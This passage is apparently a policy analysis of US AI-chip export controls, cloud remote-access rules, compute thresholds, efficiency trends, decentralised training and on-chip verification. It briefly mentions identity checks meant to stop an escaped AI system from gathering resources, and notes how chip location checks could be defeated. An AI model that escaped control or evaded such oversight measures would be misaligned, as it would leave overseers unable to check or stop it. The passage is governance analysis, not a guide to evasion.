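A week before Biden left office, his administration published a much more ambitious scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips "to any end user in any destination". The bureau wanted to keep the largest clusters in countries where theft or diversion was unlikely while still letting smaller buyers elsewhere get chips, and it used the quantity of chips to distinguish the two.

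Buyers in 18 close allies and partners could get chips without an individual licence. In most other countries, an exception covered small orders. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as a total processing performance (TPP) of 26,900,000 a year for each recipient, or

26,900,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

A university buying 300 H100s would have used less than a fifth of that allowance. The allowance would have protected small users better than the earlier controls, which apply from the first chip.

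Larger buyers would have lost out whatever they used the chips for. Most countries outside the group of allies had an allocation of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027, and BIS declined to set figures for later years. A drug company that wanted 5,000 chips would have competed for its country's allocation with companies training language models. Cloud companies could apply for a separate authorisation for their data centres. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a company from a favoured country needed only one such authorisation to build worldwide. The security requirements included FedRAMP High, the strictest general standard for cloud services used by the US government. The tenants of an authorised data centre, including those who never trained a model, would have shared its costs.

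The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters that training produces. According to Faegre Drinker, this control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model is closed-weight if its developer has not published the weights. The bureau reasoned that the weights are the valuable part, because outsiders often know a model's basic design or can work it out. This was the only export control on frontier models themselves. It required nothing of a chemist with any number of chips, but it would have been hard to enforce against someone who copied the weights.

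In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The chip controls from before 2025 remained.

### Conditions on renting in the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China also imposed conditions on Chinese cloud companies that rent the chips out. The buyer must have know-your-customer procedures that keep out military users, intelligence users and companies on American blacklists. The exporter must give BIS a list of all intended remote customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or any of six other places.

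The list has no minimum rental size, so a Shanghai hospital that planned to rent one H200 for an afternoon would belong on it, as would a film studio or a bank. The exporter must also verify, through the Chinese cloud company if necessary, that these customers will not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees.

Suppose the hospital trains a small neural network to find tumours in scans. One H200 can perform about 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, which is enough to train a modest network. Read literally, the condition forbids the hospital to give that network to another hospital without American permission. The Diffusion Rule restricted only the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred million times as many, whereas this condition has no threshold. But it applies to far fewer places, because it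 covers only chips sold to China under these licences.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of additional paperwork. That estimate covers the application forms and does not appear to include the time cloud companies will spend checking their customers.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for use at home. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), attributes this to BIS guidance from 2009, repeated in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The chip stayed where it was and the customer received only the results, so nothing had been exported.

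The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, avoids this position without fully abandoning it. The rule still controls the movement of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. If a data centre starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but Wiley's narrower reading fits the text better.

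Data centres that were already supplying these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case.

#### Headquarters instead of purpose

The rule sorts customers by ownership. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 arms-embargoed countries. Iraq is one of them, so an Iraqi oil company renting a large cluster in Dubai to interpret seismic surveys would be covered. So would Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide company owned by Sinochem of Beijing, if it rented enough chips to study crop genomes. A French company with no such parent could rent 100,000 chips in Norway to train a frontier model without being affected by this part of the rule.

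The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, so a cloud company also has to investigate the ownership of customers who turn out to have no connection with China.

#### What counts as significant

The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ (989.4 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

It takes fewer chips to reach it with newer models. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them are enough, and they would fill fewer than five of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks.

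Real training runs often achieve around 40 percent of peak speed. At that rate, 758 H100s perform

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

They would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.6 years

to reach the threshold in the 2023 order and in California's SB 53. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a year and three weeks. Training at 8 bits could at best halve these times. A customer just above the limit is therefore a long way from being able to train a model above 10²⁶ operations in any useful time.

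The same customer could still train an impressive model. DeepSeek reported that training its December 2024 model, V3, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. With 758 such chips, that would take about five months.

Earlier limits varied enormously.

| Provision | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, reports on clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 |
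| SB 1047, duties on cluster operators | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, allocation for most countries | 790 million TPP over three years | 50,000 |
| Diffusion Rule, exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 758 |
| January 2026 rule, list of remote customers | None | Less than one |
| 2024 cloud proposal, identity checks | None | Any server, with or without a GPU |

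For customers outside frontier AI, the limit's unit matters as much as its number. TPP measures speed, so the limit applies however long the customer uses the machines. Suppose a Chinese-owned engineering firm rents 800 H100s for a weekend to simulate the airflow around a train. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 5.5 × 10²² operations in 48 hours, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The firm would still be over the limit, unless BIS decides that short rentals don't count.

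It is also unclear whether BIS would add together the computing power of several customers. The rule's summary refers to computing power for "companies", while its detailed description refers to "an entity". If ten Chinese drug companies each rented 80 H100s from the same data centre, each would be far below the limit, but together they would exceed it. If BIS counts them together, a cloud company has to establish who owns every customer, however small. Otherwise, it need not check customers with fewer than 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster lists the limit and the method of aggregation among the issues companies should consider commenting on.

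#### Linked data centres

Operators must also count the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, a cloud company could stay below the limit by putting 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings.

The description also fits much of the ordinary cloud. Companies connect data centres in this way so that a bank's website keeps working when one building loses power. A provider with 400 H100s for a Chinese customer in Frankfurt and another 400 in Dublin might be over the limit because of its backup arrangements, even if no job ever used all 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from those that serve everyone else. That would reduce the legal risk, but the cloud would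 run less efficiently.

#### An exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts one kind of work, commercial recommender systems, from its licence requirement. BIS exempts these systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would clearly benefit.

A recommender is an AI system, often a very large neural network running on the same chips as a language model. The rule therefore exempts a widespread commercial use of AI while covering simulations of molecules and trains, which may involve no AI. Its drafters could have exempted these simulations just as easily.

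Enforcing a distinction between recommenders and language models would be harder. None of the classifiers in the recent studies of power use and chip readings can distinguish training one from training the other, and many newer recommenders use the same type of network as language models. A data centre will have to rely on what its customer declares, what it knows of the customer's business, and perhaps an inspection of the software. If that evidence is enough to classify ByteDance's jobs, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a drug company's.

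#### Model weights and five more countries

The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States kept the controls that apply to general-purpose hardware and dropped the one that applied only to frontier models. A company may now need an American licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese engineering firm, but it does not need one under the rescinded control to store a frontier model's weights abroad.

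A further change affects many more people. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. The 12 million limit does not apply to this requirement. A Brazilian university that wants eight H100s for chemistry apparently needs a licence, even if nobody else will use them. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, it could have bought 1,700 a year.

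### The government's reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from renting chips to avoid the limits on shipping them, and there is good evidence that companies were doing this. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, had rented access to A100s through third parties. CNAS (2023) listed access to cloud computing among the issues BIS left unresolved when it tightened its chip limits in October 2023. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company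 in Singapore, of selling such access to Chinese customers.

The five new licence requirements address a different problem, smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China.

Renting ten thousand chips is nearly as useful for training as owning them, so a ban on sales that ignored rentals made little sense. The cloud rule is so broad because it was designed to stop people from evading the shipping rule, which applies to any Chinese company and any use. If the cloud rule covered only frontier AI, Chinese drug companies could rent the chips they cannot freely buy. That would do no obvious harm to the policy on frontier AI, but someone would have to check what the companies were doing.

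BIS has defended some of the breadth of its chip controls by pointing to weapons simulation, but in its introduction to the November rule it relies almost entirely on AI. It justifies the limit as a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, then lists military uses of those models. The limit is cautious for training, as the 10.6 years suggest, but it is not a natural boundary for running models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and fits on two servers with eight H100s each, so 758 chips could run 47 copies. A limit low enough to prevent anyone from running a single copy would have to be below 16 chips, and would cover thousands of ordinary businesses and university departments.

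### The industry's objections

The rule is already in force, but companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Johnson points out that issuing it as an "interim final rule" let the department skip much of the usual process, which would have required it to consider objections first. Earlier comments might have settled questions such as whether to count customers together.

The rule makes assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster also considers some of these "contestable". BIS had told companies for years that selling computing power was not an export, so operators who relied on that advice have a fair complaint.

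AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The total alone is little help in judging whether the rule is too broad, because much of that business may have involved the Chinese AI laboratories that BIS meant to stop, and the total does not separate them from other customers. SemiAnalysis expects some of these laboratories to train models in China and run them on machines abroad.

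Some objections concern rules that may come next. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Nanos and colleagues still listed as forthcoming legislation in December. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under the export regulations even when no chip moves. Those regulations cover far more than AI chips, so the scope of the controls would depend on how BIS used its new power. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud providers to need more customer verification and records of individual transactions. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that this and a related bill would probably also slow AI development in the United States. That is plausible for companies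 that sell computing power abroad, but it is a weaker objection to a rule with a high threshold, which would not affect most of their customers.

### Evidence from the first licences

After the February deadline, BIS will have better information than anyone has published so far, because it will hold applications from data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries and can ask for each customer's industry, number of chips and rental length. If it published those figures without names, outsiders could see how many customers above 12 million TPP were building language models and how many were doing something else. It would also need to publish how often it granted licences to each group, because a quick approval for a drug company would do much less harm than a refusal.

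The figures would also show what BIS would lose by choosing a limit closer to the frontier. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a customer needs about 29,000 H100s, with a total TPP of

29,000 × 15,830 ≈ 460 million,

or 38 times the present limit. Customers between the two limits are the ones in dispute. If they are mostly AI laboratories training models like DeepSeek's V3, BIS has a reason to keep the lower limit. If they are mostly engineers, geneticists and film studios, it could raise the limit, or extend the exception for recommenders to them.

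BIS could help short-term customers without waiting for the figures by setting a limit of 10²⁵ operations a year. This would treat a steady customer almost exactly as the present rule does, because 758 H100s running all year at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Providers could estimate each customer's total from the customer's bills. A laboratory that rented 30,000 chips would exceed the limit in about ten days. The engineering firm with 800 chips for a weekend would use about half of one percent of it.

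## Will dangerous AI keep needing large, distinct clusters?

A rule with a high compute threshold works only while dangerous AI takes a lot of compute. As training methods improve, a regulator has to lower the threshold or miss capable models. A lower threshold would also cover university clusters and company server rooms, most of which are used for other work. The case for separation therefore depends partly on a forecast of how long the most dangerous models will need clusters that few organizations own.

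### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is the number of operations, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they needed models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. They found three such families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

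e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9,

or about six.

The range around that figure runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the newest model family, LLaMA 3.1, which implies gains of about 20-fold a year, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got ninefold a year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* summarises older research, which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

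The central estimate also implies that AI would keep improving even if the size of training runs were frozen. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning. California and New York use the same 10²⁶ figure to define a frontier model, so their laws could miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that Anthropic's strongest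 models took more.

Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining score but rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

In late November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. But Kaplan's figures put most Claude models within a factor of ten of the threshold, so a threshold that looks too low for the largest training runs may be about right for other models that also matter.

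### Small runs inside very large companies

Anthropic still spends heavily on compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours. Even at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the run would cost about $390 million, or 4 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for other training runs, serving customers, and experiments.

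Experiments matter here because they are how developers find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

A laboratory with the same labour and ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should consider limits on research compute. If the estimate is right, discovering an efficient method may still require a large cluster even when using the method no longer does. A regulator could monitor those who discover such methods fairly easily, but would find it much harder to monitor everyone who could use them after publication.

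### A cluster that shrinks sixfold a year

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same result needs about 4,900 chips after one year, 810 after two and 135 after three. Several American universities already own clusters of that last size. Other rates of improvement from the research give very different chip counts.

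| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 2.5-fold | 29,000 | 11,600 | 4,600 | 1,800 |
| Sixfold | 29,000 | 4,900 | 810 | 135 |
| Ninefold | 29,000 | 3,300 | 360 | 40 |
| 50-fold | 29,000 | 590 | 12 | Fewer than 1 |

At 2.5-fold, a regulator could still pick out the relevant clusters in three years' time. At ninefold, the list would include many chemistry departments.

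The table assumes that the rate stays constant, that everyone learns of each improvement at once, and that the improvements work equally well at every size. The last assumption is the weakest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small runs and more in large ones. In an invented example, a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the model, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A method that helped Anthropic at 10²⁶ operations might therefore help less on 135 chips. Ho and colleagues raised the same possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

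Other omissions make the table too reassuring. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's outputs, and distillation is an obvious way for the owner of a small cluster to catch up. The table also counts only H100s. A B200 is more than twice as fast, so the same work would take fewer than half as many chips.

Meanwhile, clusters of 29,000 H100s are becoming less distinctive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that a lot of AI compute was outside the top laboratories. Chipmakers are quickly adding more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Broadcom, which builds Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A cluster of 29,000 H100s would be about 1.5 percent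 of that.

### Training across distant sites

A developer could also spread the same number of chips across several sites. Slow connections between sites usually make this difficult. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the need for communication by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In the researchers' experiments, the sites communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training.

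The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. With a trillion tokens of text, that took

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations,

about 1,700 times fewer than 10²⁶. In 2025 the company's INTELLECT-2 project used machines contributed by outsiders for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Scattered machines suit this work well, because each can write answers independently and send back only the text. Then, in March 2026, the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. By the same formula, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 210 times fewer than 10²⁶.

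In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it infeasible to train frontier models over the internet, and internet training is still far behind the frontier. But 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP is close to what the example's run would need after three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains. If those gains carry over to small runs, volunteers with rented servers could match a frontier model from three years earlier.

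The largest companies split training across sites for a different reason, usually that no single site has enough power. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data centre near Atlanta with one in Wisconsin so that they could work on the same training jobs. Inspectors could easily find either building. A developer trying to hide a run would need much smaller sites. Keeping each one below the November 2026 American rule's threshold of 758 H100s would mean splitting 29,000 chips among 39 sites. After one year of sixfold gains, seven sites would be enough. The rule counts linked data centres together, but officials would have to know about the link.

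### Inference and models that fit on a gaming card

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, and suppose that it attempts one problem 1,000 times, writing 100,000 tokens each time:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is 100,000 times as much compute as a single answer of 1,000 tokens, yet a server with eight H100s at peak speed would finish in 42 minutes. Real inference runs well below peak, so several hours is more likely. The work doesn't need a cluster, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count it.

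Running thousands of AI agents all day takes a great many chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute over a model's life than training did. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, while the second is closer to what TPP measures. A limit in TPP would therefore have missed much of the growth. Copies of a model also don't need fast links to each other, so a company can run them in many ordinary data centres alongside other customers' software.

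Using a model has become cheaper very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could do this for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents.

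The 13-fold figure is for running models, so it doesn't conflict with the sixfold figure for training them. It also depends on which test is used. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

Some capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, can now run without a data centre. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with room to spare. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA. These measures mostly cover knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, so a small model could be further behind at long, complicated tasks. Even so, a rule on clusters can affect such a model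 only while someone is training it, because after its release it can run on a gaming card.

### How long the largest clusters stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that greater efficiency spreads capabilities to people with less compute but also helps the owners of large clusters. A new method that lets a university match last year's best models also lets the leading laboratory surpass this year's. New dangers should therefore appear first in models trained on the largest clusters, where a government can require tests. Defenders then have some time before anyone else can reproduce those models.

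The sixfold estimate gives an idea of how much time. If one owner has *r* times fewer chips than another and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller owner is behind by

ln *r* ÷ ln *g* years.

A university with 300 H100s has about 1/98 as many as the cluster in the example. It would be 2.6 years behind at sixfold a year and about five years behind at 2.5-fold, and either lag would give useful warning.

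Releasing a model's weights shortens the warning time considerably, to something closer to the year or less that Epoch AI measured, and theft would eliminate it. Pilz, Heim and Brown's reply therefore depends on developers keeping the most dangerous models private and secure.

The reply also depends on defenders using the time. If a frontier model finds flaws in widely used software, the vendor can issue a patch within weeks, but hospitals and water companies may take years to install it. For some biological weapons there may be no adequate defence to prepare, and the leading laboratory's better model does not make an older one harmless. The reply also fails if the crucial advance is a new idea that works on a small cluster, because the largest developers might not be first.

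The forum exchange about Kaplan's figures concerns a plan that relies heavily on this lead. The plan is to publish new training methods openly, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN thinks unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, if they aren't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. The training figure and the efficiency gain are both guesses, but this is the right way to frame the question. A frontier model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations shows that compute thresholds are becoming outdated, but a regulator also needs to know whether that model was dangerous.

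### A treaty limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that would cover small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a facility that international inspectors can monitor. That threshold is about one forty-seventh of the American limit of November 2026.

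The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². The ban would cover a new run on the scale of DeepSeek's 2024 model V3, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Rahman and Tajdari note that inference would remain legal.

The limit of 16 makes more sense beside the ban. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

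or five years, to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could hardly break the rule by accident, and would find it slow to break on purpose. But after a single year of sixfold gains, the same machine could match a model at the limit in ten months. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, because without that its thresholds would soon be out of date. What begins as a rule on hardware ends up covering what computer scientists may study.

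Sixteen H100s cost about $480,000, so very few individuals own that many, but plenty of organisations do. The table converts some typical equipment using TPP. Apart from El Capitan, the owners are illustrative.

| Owner | Equipment | Equivalent in H100s | Would it have to register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry department | Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | No |
| Engineering firm | One server with eight B200s | 18 | Yes |
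| Film studio | 44 L40S cards | 16.3 | Probably |
| Hospital running two copies of a trillion-parameter model | Four servers with eight H100s each | 32 | Yes |
| University research cluster | 300 H100s | 300 | Yes |
| Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan | About 44,500 MI300As | 44,000 | Yes |

The film studio would have to register only if inspectors treated the L40S as an AI chip. The engineering firm is a more telling case, since it owns one standard server and would have to register because chips have become faster since the H100. A limit set in H100s covers smaller machines with each new generation of NVIDIA chips. Gaming computers would mostly be exempt, since Rahman and Tajdari say such proposals generally leave out consumer hardware.

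Supporters of the treaty can fairly answer that registering a render farm is a small burden if it helps prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill most people, and who believes the sixfold estimate, has little reason to choose a higher limit. But this argument accepts rules on a good deal of ordinary computing, because hardly any of the owners who have to register at 16 chips would be training frontier AI.

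### Measuring the trend

Governments could test fairly cheaply whether efficiency gains carry over to small clusters. Researchers would train models with the best methods of 2023 and of 2026, using 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations for each, and compare the results at each size. At $5.60 an hour, each run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $3.9 million, and the smaller runs would cost much less. If the newer methods helped much more in the large runs than in the small ones, the table's later columns would be too pessimistic, and large clusters would stay distinct for longer.

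The models should be tested for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a simulated company network, because chemistry and mathematics exams are a poor guide to those abilities. A public body could then keep two records for each test: the fewest operations anyone has used to train a model that passes, and the smallest machine that can run such a model. The first record would be reliable only if developers disclosed how many operations they used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, and whether they had distilled another model.

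If the first record stayed above 10²⁵ for several years, a rule on training could ignore any cluster smaller than about 2,900 H100s, assuming a 100-day run. If it fell from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²³ in three years, the rule would have to cover clusters as small as about 150 H100s. If the second record reached a gaming card within months of the first model to pass, no cluster threshold would stop that ability from spreading, and governments would need to act before developers released the model.

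## What controls cost people who build no frontier AI

The US government has already restricted AI models after their release once, and people its order did not cover lost access too. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The order was an export control on two models and did not mention chips or data centres, but in effect it still failed the test of separation.

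The June withdrawal actually burdened people. Many of the other burdens in this debate are forecasts, because the rules that would cause them never took effect.

### What cloud customers would have to reveal

The privacy a cloud customer loses depends on what a rule requires. If a small drug company rents 200 GPUs, an identity check records its name, address and means of payment, which its bank already has. A usage report shows how many chips it ran each week, so a rival who saw the report could tell when a large project began. Monitoring that identified its programs could reveal what it was researching, and a classifier's false alarms would give investigators a reason to examine that research.

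Cloud companies already hold much of this information, so the new risk is that officials who receive it might misuse or lose it. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) asks who the government's verifiers would be and how they would keep the information secure. No American compute rule has been in force long enough to show how well officials would protect it.

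A provider can limit what it passes on. Ansari describes a proposal in which it adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading any code or data. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 28 million H100-hours, even at peak 16-bit speed. Suppose a provider had to name a customer to the government only after a tenth of that, or 2.8 million hours in a year. A university running 300 H100s without a break would use

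300 × 8,760 ≈ 2.6 million hours,

so the government would never see its name.

However, providers would have to pool their totals to catch customers who split a large job among them, and someone would then hold a list of all the industry's large computing customers.

Cryptography could reduce disclosure further. In remote attestation, a machine signs a statement about its configuration and software. A laboratory could use this to prove that it ran the published version of the chemistry package Amber without revealing which molecule it simulated. The inspector checks the program's fingerprint against a known one, so the method is much less useful for researchers who write their own code. Proving facts about a training run is harder, and Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

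Bernabei and colleagues would let software on the chip collect only limited information, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold, and not the training data. Their other example, a snapshot of the model's weights, is less reassuring because weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and a hospital's model may retain details of the patients whose records it was trained on.

Some proposals would spread identity checks well beyond computing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, for any service that an escaped AI system might use to gather resources. Its examples include online banking and freelance marketplaces such as Upwork. A translator looking for work on Upwork would then have to verify her identity or prove that she is human.

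### Paperwork and lost sales

Official estimates of compliance costs are small and incomplete. BIS's figures for its January 2026 rule work out to 17 minutes of paperwork per licence application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but not to find out who ultimately owns each remote customer.

Companies' figures are far larger, but they include sales that the government meant to prevent. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion after the government required a licence for its H20 chip in April 2025, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for AI work in China, so most of this loss was an intended effect of the policy. SemiAnalysis's total for cloud business delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule also includes deals that the government meant to prevent.

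A 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provides better evidence about bystanders. It examines American suppliers after the government put export controls on one of their Chinese customers. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. The report covers export controls on technology generally, so its figures cannot be applied to AI chips. Sellers of AI chips would probably behave the same way, though, because a seller who is unsure whether a customer is covered can avoid the risk by refusing the order.

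There is much less evidence about scientists or firms that could not get chips or cloud access. BIS does not publish its refusals by field, so outsiders cannot tell how many affected chemists, for example. Even a full count would miss buyers who never applied because they expected a long wait, and those whose suppliers turned them away first.

### Controls built into the chip

Several proposals would put part of the enforcement inside the chip, and they differ greatly in what they would do to its owner.

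*Location verification* estimates where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 0.8 milliseconds must have come from within 80 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. If someone smuggled a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could defeat the test by extracting the key and answering from Singapore, so the key needs strong protection.

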